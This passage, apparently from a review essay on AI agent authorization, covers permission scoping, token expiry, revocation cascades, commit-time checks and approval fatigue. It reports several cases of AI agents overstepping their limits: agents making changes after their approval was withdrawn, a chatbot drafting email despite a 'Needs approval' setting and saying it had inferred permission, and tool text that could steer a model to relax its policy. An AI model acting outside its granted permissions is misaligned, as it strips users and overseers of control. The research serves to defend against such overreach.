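Progent checks the rules for the whole organisation first and uses the task's policy only if those rules don't settle the matter. The task's policy therefore can't override a general prohibition or a general permission. If the company allowed all agents to read customer records, the task's policy couldn't limit the assistant to the approved 40, so general rules should mostly be prohibitions.

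*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct and complete policies and for not addressing attacks on the agent's text output. It also warns that malicious tool results could lead the model to relax a policy. The solver check prevents this only if the approver refuses the change.

Another design keeps outside text from the model that predicts the initial permissions. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), before any repository text or tool output is available, a model predicts what a coding task will need, and the host software validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. Sub-agents then get their authority from within that ceiling.

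### How often does a predicted grant refuse needed work?

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) counts the tasks that lose a permission they need, which Progent's tests do not. The study uses 600 invented office tasks for a fictional company with six departments, each task labelled with the permissions it requires from a set of 15. Each permission is worth 1, 2 or 3 points depending on its risk. An agent's score is the sum of these points, which is 31 for an agent with all 15 permissions.

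The design grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the combination. Noyan trained the classifier, a fairly small language model called RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100:

| Controls | Risk-weighted permissions removed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
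| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

Choosing permissions by task removes far more than choosing them by role. The role limits left an average score of 22.35 per task. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.85, of which only about 0.53 was for permissions the task didn't need.

The 84.4% still overstates how well the system does, because it compares the system with an agent that has every permission in the company and counts wrongly removed permissions as a success. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The role limits raised the classifier's score by 0.2 points only because they removed permissions that two tasks needed.

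Missing permissions are the main problem. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, and no version met both standards. At the settings used to compare the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 denied a needed permission on 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for RoBERTa, but it granted an unneeded permission on 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for RoBERTa. With 100 test tasks, a result of 23% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 16% to 32%.

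Forbidding combinations of permissions had no effect while the classifier was in place. When Noyan removed the classifier, banning these combinations reduced the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. One rule barred any agent that could read the database from making web requests, although most of the blocked tasks never used the database. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair. Checking what an agent has done, as *Bounded Agents* proposes, should avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan didn't test that.

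All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study doesn't show what happens when an attacker changes the task description, which the classifier would accept without checking.

The permissions are also too coarse for the manager's report. At best, the classifier would give the assistant `database_read` and `email_send_external`, which are the right two permissions out of 15 but don't specify the approved records or Alice. Noyan found that `database_read` alone accounted for 34% of the risk from unneeded permissions, and concluded that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier. That seems right, because a classifier can pick the operations for a grant, but something else has to fill in the resources and argument limits.

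### Using rules that already exist

Most companies have already decided which people can open which files. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to these decisions without rewriting them. They use OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, and extend each permission like this:

new viewers = old viewers ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents acting for an old viewer)

An agent is in scope while it has an active session in the relevant part of the organisation. The assistant can read record 17 if the manager can read it, she has delegated to the assistant, and the assistant has a session in the report project. If the manager changes jobs and can no longer read the record, the assistant loses access too, without anyone having to find its grant.

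Ibrahim and Li prove that their overlay leaves people's own access unchanged. They also prove that an agent has a permission only if some person has it, a valid delegation chain leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in the right scope.

The proof doesn't establish that the person delegated that particular operation. In the basic rules, a delegation only links a person to an agent. Suppose the manager can read and edit the records, and wants the assistant only to read them. If the same scope covers both operations, the assistant can also edit the records unless somebody adds a condition to the link. The proof alone therefore doesn't guarantee the restriction in the paper's own example, where an agent may read documents but not change the code.

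The overlay is fast enough for ordinary use. In simulated file-sharing and chat systems with up to 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. The overlay made the average check take up to 2.2 times as long, so a minority of checks must have been much slower. The component that adds and removes relationships needs the same protection as a registry, because a false relationship can create a permission.

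On the web, the owner of the resource may be a stranger. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose that each website publish a file called `agent-permissions.json`, modelled on the `robots.txt` files that tell search engines which pages to skip. A shop selling kettles could include this rule:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#place-order",
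  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

One rule lets an agent click the order button once a person has confirmed the order. Other rules can limit how often an agent acts, for example to ten posts an hour. A site can also publish guidelines in ordinary language and point agents to an API, a direct interface for software.

A manifest isn't a grant from the user. The shop can permit agents to place orders, but it can't authorise one to spend a customer's money. The agent should therefore do only what both sides allow:

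permitted actions = user's grant ∩ website's manifest

The agent's browser software can check rules about buttons and forms before clicking, but the written guidelines work only if the model follows them. A site could also hide malicious instructions in the guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise treating the text as untrusted.

Nothing forces an agent to read the file. Marro and colleagues expect this to matter less if the big agent developers comply, as the big search engines did with `robots.txt`, but they acknowledge that companies collecting data often ignored `robots.txt`. They also expect manifests to appeal less to sites that depend on advertising. A manifest would be useful when an agent's developer wants to cooperate but doesn't know the rules. It would have done little for Amazon, because Meta refused even when Amazon asked it directly to keep Muse away.

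### Choosing a less intrusive plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate permissions from the agent's plan. Their system arranges permissions in a hierarchy and looks for the cheapest set that covers every call in the plan. In outline, the problem is

minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

such that, for each call, at least one s with x(s) = 1 covers it

Here, s is a possible permission, and x(s) is 1 if the agent gets it and 0 if it doesn't.

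Which permission the program picks depends on the weight assigned to each one. Suppose the plan needs the phone number in record 17. One available permission covers every field in the 40 approved records, and another covers every customer's phone number. Either is sufficient, and neither contains the other. The program picks the one with the lower weight, so it picks the first if the weights are 4 and 5, and the second if they are swapped. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique. When it isn't, "least privilege" partly reflects the judgement of whoever set the weights.

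A bigger limitation is that the program takes the plan as given. Imagine that the company has 12,000 customer records, and that the assistant can read and edit all of them and upload files to an outside analysis service. The local and hosted plans for the report would then compare like this:

| | Records read | Data sent to the analysis service |
|---|---|---|
| Local plan | 40 | None |
| Hosted plan | 12,000 | All 12,000 records |

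If the assistant proposes the hosted plan, a perfect optimiser removes only the permission to edit, because the plan needs everything else. The assistant still reads 300 times as many records as the report requires and uploads them all to another company. Switching to the local plan removes the permission to edit, access to 11,960 records and the upload. If both plans produce a good enough report, choosing between them matters much more than trimming the hosted plan's permissions.

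Agents often make this kind of choice badly, as the experiment with standard and powerful tools showed. If an agent planned to change an employee's manager through the database override, an optimiser would correctly identify the override as necessary for that plan. Any test that fixes the plan in advance therefore misses the agent's poor choice of tool.

Elastic least privilege, the proposal from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, would show the agent the cost of each option while it plans. The agent starts with little authority and can borrow more for a limited time, within a limit set by its owner. In their suggested scale, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The price also rises as an agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the largest share of any forbidden combination that it has already accumulated, the multiplier is

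s = 1 / (1 − φ)

One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. An agent with one of the three gets a multiplier of 1.5, and an agent with two gets a multiplier of 3. The system refuses to grant the third at any price. Each one counts until the agent's session ends, even if the agent gives up the permission, because the data may still be in its context.

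This could steer the assistant away from the hosted plan, because adding an upload to sensitive records doubles the multiplier. But the rule might also stop the report. Customer records contain sensitive data, and some may also contain text written by outsiders. Once the assistant has read a record with both, it can't get permission to mail anyone, including Alice. A rule based on the recipient and the approved text could let that message through. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa present the scheme as a research agenda and haven't tested whether models respond sensibly to the prices.

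Even if they do, a hijacked model could ignore the prices, so the grant still has to enforce the limit. The company can get some of the benefit without prices by writing the first grant for the local plan. If the assistant tries the hosted plan, the decision point refuses it and returns a message, like Progent's, telling the assistant to look for another way. If the assistant still asks for all 12,000 records, it should tell the manager what the local plan can't do and why the report needs it.

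## How can permissions be made to end on time?

The manager's grant for the partner report expires at 17:00 on Friday. If the assistant sends the report at 14:10 on Thursday and nothing else ends the grant, it can go on reading the 40 customer records for almost 27 hours after it has any reason to. A permission can end in four ways, which depend on different things working:

| The permission ends | In the report example | What has to work |
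|---|---|---|
| At a set time | At 17:00 on Friday | The clock of the service that checks it |
| After a set number of uses | After one message to Alice | A count that covers every service accepting it |
| With its task | When the mail service confirms delivery | Something outside the model that decides the task is over |
| When someone withdraws it | When the manager changes her mind | A message that reaches every service in time |

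A time limit is the most dependable way to end a permission, because it takes effect even if the network is down and the manager has forgotten about it. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases for distributed file systems in 1989. Under a lease, a server lets another machine rely on a cached copy of a file for a fixed term. If that machine becomes unreachable, the server only has to wait for the term to run out. Temporal role-based access control, which Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari proposed in 2001, added schedules to roles, so that a hospital could turn on a night-duty role every evening and turn it off every morning. Schedules suit people who work shifts, but they suit agents less well, because an agent's task might take ten minutes or three days.

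Ending a permission with its task is closest to what the manager wants, but it is hard to automate. If the assistant decides when the task is over, it can keep its access by never finishing. A limit on uses has a similar problem, since a permission to send one message stays open until the assistant sends it. It therefore makes sense to combine the limits and end the permission at whichever comes first. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), the draft that routes every delegation through a server, gives an example in which an agent may read one folder until 22:00, in at most ten calls.

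### Issuing a credential only when the agent needs it

The agent's identity can safely last for months because it proves only which program is running and gives no access by itself. With just-in-time issuance, the agent keeps that identity but receives a credential only when it is about to act, and the credential covers only that action.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, apply this to agents that manage cloud infrastructure. Suppose an agent wants to open a port in a company's firewall:

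1. The agent proposes the exact change, and an approval system checks it and signs a certificate. The certificate contains the operation, its target and arguments, a validity period and a single-use number called a nonce.
2. When the agent asks to go ahead, a broker compares the request with the certificate. It also checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the firewall hasn't changed since the approval.
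3. The broker records the nonce in a database that rejects duplicates, so a second request with the same certificate fails.
4. The broker gets a temporary credential from the cloud provider, makes the change and logs the result.

The agent never holds a credential that can change the firewall, but this helps only if the provider rejects changes from everyone except the broker, apart from a separate route for human emergencies.

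Recording the nonce early can waste an approval. If the broker crashes after step 3, it can't use the certificate again unless it can prove that no change took place. He and Yu simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 that happened before the broker contacted the provider, nothing changed and the agent needed a new approval. In the other 25, the broker queried the provider and recorded every outcome correctly, without repeating a change.

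The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and 137 milliseconds to a firewall change on AWS. Getting the credential took 12 of the 28 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 47 of the 137 on AWS. On AWS, checking whether the firewall had changed took longer than issuing the credential. These delays hardly matter for an occasional firewall change. However, AWS began rejecting credential requests when the broker handled more than about 240 a second.

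The credential can still outlast the action. AWS's minimum lifetime for these credentials is 900 seconds, so a change that takes less than a second leaves a valid credential behind for almost 15 minutes. The nonce only stops the broker from issuing another credential, so a thief could still use the existing one. He and Yu reduce this risk by restricting the credential to one operation on one resource, and by sending changes through the broker's own proxy when AWS can't check the arguments. The credential can be single-use only if the service that carries out the action records that it has been used.

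### How long does a withdrawn token keep working?

Suppose the assistant gets a five-minute token at 10:00 and the manager revokes it at 10:01. A mail service that checks only the signature and expiry will accept it until 10:05. If the service also downloads a revocation list every minute, it will stop accepting the token by about 10:02. The extra time is at most

min(time left on the token, refresh interval + delivery delay)

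An agent can do a lot in that time. Here are the results for one that makes two calls a second, ignoring delivery delays:

| How the service checks for revocation | Latest time it accepts the token | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 10:05:00 | 480 |
| New list every minute | 10:02:00 | Up to 120 |
| New list every five seconds | 10:01:05 | Up to 10 |
| It asks the issuer about every call | About 10:01:00 | Almost none |

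He and Yu's measurements fit this arithmetic. Their broker checked for revocations every five seconds, and it started rejecting requests an average of 2.6 seconds after a revocation and at most 5.2 seconds after. Those times are about half the interval and the whole interval, plus a little network delay.

The arithmetic assumes that each refresh succeeds. If an attacker blocks access to the list and the mail service keeps using its old copy, the token still works until 10:05. A short lifetime therefore matters even when a service checks for revocations. The broker is stricter about a blocked connection. It discards its copy after five seconds and refuses every request until it gets a new one. This closes the gap, but an outage of the revocation service then stops all the agents' changes. Frequent refreshes also create traffic. A thousand services make about 17 requests a second if they refresh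 every minute, and 200 if they refresh every five seconds.

Every certificate contains the number of the revocation period in which it was issued, and raising the current number cancels all earlier certificates. The broker needs only this number, not a list of individual tokens, so a revocation can be distributed quickly in an emergency. The method is a poor way to withdraw a single permission, because every other pending action then needs a new approval.

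Clock errors can lengthen a token's life. Suppose all clocks are within ε of the true time. If the issuer's clock is fast by ε, it writes an expiry that is ε too late. If the service's clock is slow by ε, it accepts the token for another ε after that. A token with lifetime L can therefore work for up to

L + 2ε

If each clock can be off by up to 30 seconds, a five-minute token might last six minutes. Errors in the other direction would cut that to four minutes, which could interrupt the agent's work.

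### Long tasks and short tokens

Very short token lifetimes make long tasks more likely to be interrupted. An eight-hour job needs 96 five-minute tokens. If each request for a token has a 0.1% chance of failing and the software doesn't retry, there is a 9.2% chance that the job will stop partway. With one-hour tokens, the job needs only eight, and the chance falls to 0.8%. An agent that loses access between two linked changes may also leave the records half updated, which could be worse than not starting.

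Sweeney recommends that an agent's tokens expire after 15 minutes and forbids lifetimes over an hour. The delegation server keeps the user's long-lived credentials in a vault and gives the agent only these short-lived tokens. A rival draft would also give agents refresh tokens, which they can exchange for new access tokens while the user is offline. Sweeney's choice seems safer, because someone who takes over the agent doesn't get a credential they can use to renew access for days.

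Before renewing a token, the server should also check that the underlying grant is still active and the task is still open, and it should never let the new token outlast the grant. If the server renews any unexpired token, an agent can keep a five-minute permission indefinitely by renewing it every four minutes. Suppose the assistant's grant for the partner report ends at 17:00 on Friday. A token renewed at 16:58 should then last only two minutes, after which the manager has to decide whether to extend the grant.

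### When a grant in the middle of a chain ends

In the customer-database example, the assistant's token expires at 11:00. If the assistant could give the data agent a token that lasted until 11:30, it could keep its access for another half hour by asking the data agent to run its searches. The service therefore rejects any child token that expires later than its parent. The same rule applies to renewal, so the data agent can't get a token lasting past 11:00 until the assistant has renewed its own.

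Revoking the last token in a chain may achieve little, because the data agent can issue the query agent another one. To stop the search, the company has to withdraw the data agent's grant or its right to delegate.

If the manager withdraws the assistant's grant, both agents below it should also lose access. This is fairly easy when the database receives the whole chain, because it only has to check its revocation list for the assistant's token. If each agent presents a separate token from a server, the server has to find and cancel every token that came from the withdrawn grant. Sweeney's draft requires the server to cancel the named token within one second and the rest within five, but it reports no tests of whether a server can do this. It also recommends at most five levels of delegation, because the number of tokens can grow quickly. For example, if every agent delegates to three others,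 five levels contain 363 tokens.

It gets harder when an agent has more than one source of authority. Suppose the data agent works for the report assistant and for a billing assistant:

```
manager -> report assistant  -> data agent -> query agent
manager -> billing assistant -> data agent
```

If the report assistant withdraws its delegation, a simple cascade stops the data agent and everything below it, so the billing work fails as well. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, instead let an agent keep its authority while at least one valid path to it remains. If G is the graph of delegations, reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point, and e is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that lose authority are

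reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

A program can calculate this by following the arrows once with e and once without it. Here it reaches the same agents both times, so no agent loses authority.

A cascade can also stop too few agents. Suppose the billing path doesn't exist and the query agent belongs to a partner firm. If the company's system follows delegations only between its own agents, it stops the data agent but misses the query agent.

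If both assistants withdraw their delegations at the same time, the program has to remove both before it recalculates who still has authority. If it checks each withdrawal separately, it will find each time that the other path still exists, and the data agent will keep working even though no valid path remains.

A partner firm can check the result without contacting a central server. For each surviving agent, the firm needs a signed path with no withdrawn delegations. For each stopped agent, it needs a signed, complete list of the delegations that agent received, showing that each one is either withdrawn or from another stopped agent. It also needs a signed list of all the agents to confirm that none has been left out.

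Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several sources of authority, so the problem does occur in real frameworks. VERA kept all 320 shared agents that a simple cascade would have stopped, but this follows from its definition and mainly shows that the software works. VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so it doesn't fit a rule that requires two people to approve. It also relies on other software to deliver withdrawals, so a partner that hasn't received one will still act as if the authority were valid.

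The surviving path has to carry the right permission. If the billing assistant lets the data agent read only invoices, that path doesn't allow it to read customer records. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a related danger. The data agent may still be running a search it started for the report assistant. If that search continues, the agent is still using the withdrawn authority, even though the agent itself is allowed to keep running. In the paper's design, each piece of work has a record of the grants it relies on. After a withdrawal, the work can continue only if the system explicitly moves it to other grants that are sufficient on their own.

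### An approval that lapses before the action

Even a withdrawal that spreads instantly can arrive after the last check. Suppose the decision point permits the message to Alice at 14:10 and the mail service queues it. The manager withdraws her approval at 14:12, and the message leaves at 14:15. The decision at 14:10 was correct, and comparing the text and recipient again would reveal nothing wrong, because neither has changed.

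*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws that had been fixed in three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, an approval survived a change that should have cancelled it. For example, a person could approve running a script, and the agent could still run it after somebody had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the agent did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the flaws were in OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are in other products.

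The proposed solution is commit-time authorization. The service checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible step that makes the action take effect, so nothing can change in between. It needs one complete justification for the action:

- a live grant that covers exactly this action
- proof that the facts behind the approval, such as the version of the report, are still current
- confirmation that any required earlier steps have finished
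- a match between the request and what the person approved
- confirmation that nobody has cancelled this part of the work

All of these have to belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager approves version 7 of the report, and the assistant then revises it. She approves version 8 but then withdraws that approval, forgetting to withdraw the earlier one. A service that checks each condition separately might find a live approval, the one for version 7, and an approval that names the current version, the withdrawn one. It would then send version 8, even though no live approval covers it. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this error only in constructed cases, but it would be easy to make when different services supply the facts.

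A single indivisible check is difficult if one service stores the approvals and another sends the mail. In that case, the approval service can issue a single-use token for the exact message, and the mail service uses up the token in the same step as it sends the message. If the token lasts for τ, the message can leave at most τ + 2ε after the token is issued. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel the token, so a message with a ten-second token can still be sent up to about ten seconds after the withdrawal, unless the two services coordinate every action or can revoke the token itself.

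### Do agents notice that an approval has gone?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop by themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. After an agent's first preparation or write, the test withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the status. These are the numbers of runs in which each model made an unauthorised change when the service didn't check for it:

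| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused the others.

Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice were hard to avoid because Qwen had sent the change together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

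The silent condition was partly unfair because the agents had no way to discover that a grant had been withdrawn. But they could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes by rereading the data. GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in eight of those 14 cases, and Gemma did so in 13.

LangChain can pause while a person approves a change and then carry it out. Another test changed the facts during that pause, and in 23 runs LangChain made 28 changes without valid authority. LangChain doesn't check again after the approval, and no model could have helped because the model gets no turn between the approval and the change. With the commit-time check in place, the software refused all 28 changes.

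Ordinary benchmarks can miss cases where an agent acts after its permission has ended. In three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, the test withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still made the change every time, and the official scoring program gave them full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

The protected service made no unauthorised changes in these tests, but that result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. More interestingly, the agents could often carry on after a refusal. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet had to publish a bug fix, and the test revoked their permission to publish to the live site without telling them. When the service checked only that the files were unchanged, all 12 attempts succeeded. When it also checked the agent's permission,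 all 12 failed, and in 11 of them the agent published to a test site for which it had separate permission. The instructions had told the agents to do this, so the result doesn't show that they would find an alternative by themselves.

Strict checks also block some harmless work. One policy tied each approval to the whole record, so a change to a field that the agent hadn't read caused three or four refusals for each model. At its strictest setting, He and Yu's broker rejected a request after any change to the target, even a new label, which affected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. The broker can still miss a change made between its check and its action.

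The single-use tokens can also expire too soon. When 16 workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost none could use a 100-millisecond token in time, because the median delay before use was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds. In cloud tests with that arrangement, about 96% of changes finished within 100 milliseconds when the workers changed different records. But when all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, even with ten-second tokens, because the first change made the other approvals out of date. The lifetime should therefore be slightly longer than the slowest normal delay, since a longer lifetime only gives a withdrawn approval more time to take effect. The checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

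### What withdrawal cannot undo

Zhou and Zhang argue that the effect of a withdrawal has to depend on how far the action has got. Applied to the partner report, that gives:

| When the manager withdraws the grant | What the withdrawal stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant hasn't opened the records | The reading | Nothing |
| The assistant has read them | Further reading | Copies in its notes and drafts |
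| The mail service has accepted the report | New messages | This message may still leave |
| The mail service has timed out | A retry | Alice may or may not have the report |
| Alice has the report | The next report | Alice's copy |

Copies are a particular problem for agents that keep notes between tasks. If the assistant summarises the records on Tuesday and stores the summary in its memory, it can use the information next month without opening a record, so the system never checks the expired permission. The company would have to delete the summary or attach the same expiry to it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on such agents and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up.

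Cancelling a task may not stop work that the agent has already handed off. MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request, and Zhu and Wang describe how work can continue after everything appears to have stopped. For example, before a shutdown, an agent puts a job in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider. The company then gets a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the program exit, but another worker can still pick up the queued job and complete the reservation.

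Checking each service separately can also miss work that is still moving between services. One service may correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the next may correctly report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives.

Zhu and Wang propose stopping the work in stages. The system first blocks any new authority under the withdrawn grant. Every service then installs a barrier that rejects later actions relying on that grant, and accounts for the actions it accepted earlier. Finally, the system matches every message sent between services with a record of what happened to it at the receiving end. In a small test with no real providers, cancelling alone let a scheduled action through in both attempts, and so did blocking new authority alone in its test. With the barriers in place, the services rejected the late action.

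After a company withdraws a grant, the grant's effects can be classed as "stopped", "not stopped" or "can't tell", and waiting longer never changes "can't tell" to "stopped". If a provider offers no way to block or look up pending work, or to get a final receipt, the company can't prove that the withdrawn grant will have no further effects.

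## Can people manage explicit permissions without approving everything?

If the assistant had asked the manager before every operation, she would have faced 40 questions about the customer records alone. Her grant needed only two approvals, one for the form on Tuesday and one for the final text on Thursday. But that worked because she already knew which records the report needed and who should get it. When an agent with a narrow grant finds out partway through a task that it needs more access, it has to ask again, and people who get a lot of questions stop reading them. This is the main practical objection to explicit permissions.

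### What a 93% approval rate shows

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. This is the most quoted number in the debate, but the post gives no dates, sample size or breakdown. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite it as evidence that users will approve broad increases in authority to get their work done. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

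Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks for is harmless and a careful reviewer would approve it too. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a user who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99%, just one percentage point less than a user who approved everything without looking.

A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

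That is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 93%, though it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and people who click quickly may also reach more prompts. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was making its classifier the default, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

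Users seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. According to the same post, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably just bad, so the 39% doesn't measure security judgement, but it does suggest that people read the plans.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task and how much time they had. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. If the manager approved eleven copies to Bob while rushing to meetings, those approvals authorized the eleven messages but are weak evidence that she wants a twelfth sent.

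Some prompts don't tell even an attentive user enough to judge what they're approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

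Fatigue can also lead users to grant one very broad permission instead of answering many narrow requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node command, which in practice allows almost anything. Such a permission is explicit, because the user wrote the rule, but it is also standing and far wider than most tasks need.

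A company that relies on approvals should therefore check whether anyone is reviewing the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they can do harm. If reviewers approve everything, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows.

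### When people write their own rules

Setting rules in advance might spare people from approving every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether this works for people outside the software industry. The analysis covered 113 US residents, recruited on 4 and 5 August 2026, who each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

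Yan compared three ways of deciding:

- One group approved or refused every action.
- In the second group, a model let eight required actions run and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant.
- The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

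| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group using model review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions, and the rules didn't reliably save time.

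This is because participants mostly avoided deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, though they couldn't have known beforehand that this rule would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones.

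It is less clear why this group approved so much more when prompted. The prompts aren't fully comparable, because people who chose "never" for a category were no longer prompted about its actions. But that can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes actions blocked by "never" rules.

The experiment measured whether agents stayed within the request, not whether they prevented harm. In the rules group, 31 participants saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight. All of them approved it, and many real users might welcome the call. The day was also simulated, and Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, though the gap was similar without them.

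The four categories were much coarser than the manager's grant, so I would not conclude from this that explicit grants fail. One rule for sending information had to cover replies the user had asked for as well as a public post about being away. A rule for sending this report to Alice would be easier to settle in advance. Yan also thinks more specific rules might help, but the experiment didn't test them.

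### Do products apply the limits people set?

A well-chosen limit helps only if the product applies it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and tries out five commercial agents. It classifies each system by how users state their policy, how the software translates it into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules.

Twelve of the proposals try to reduce the user's work, eleven use formally defined rules, and twelve enforce permissions predictably, without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieves all three. Five proposals take no policy from the user and instead predict one from the request or its context, so the permissions aren't explicit unless somebody approves them. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

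For the commercial agents, Michael and Roesner created test accounts, granted access to a Gmail account or a local folder, and tried tasks under each setting. They then revoked the access and tried again. They did this in late May and early June 2026:

| Agent | What they found |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Needs approval" didn't always lead to a prompt |
| Claude Cowork | Old sessions kept access to folders, and the app had no way to revoke it |
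| ChatGPT chat | It asked about every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | It had no permission settings for its remote browser, and used Gmail freely |
| Codex | Automatic review was off by default, but once on, it covered every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot is the clearest failure. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the request as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had set an explicit limit and the product replaced it with an inference. Only blocking the tool entirely prevented this.

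These were small tests of closed products that change often, so they can't show how frequently each agent ignores a setting, and the companies may have since fixed some of the problems. But they do show that a settings page is poor evidence of what an agent can do. A better check is to try the forbidden action, then try it again after revoking access.

### Grouping several calls under one decision

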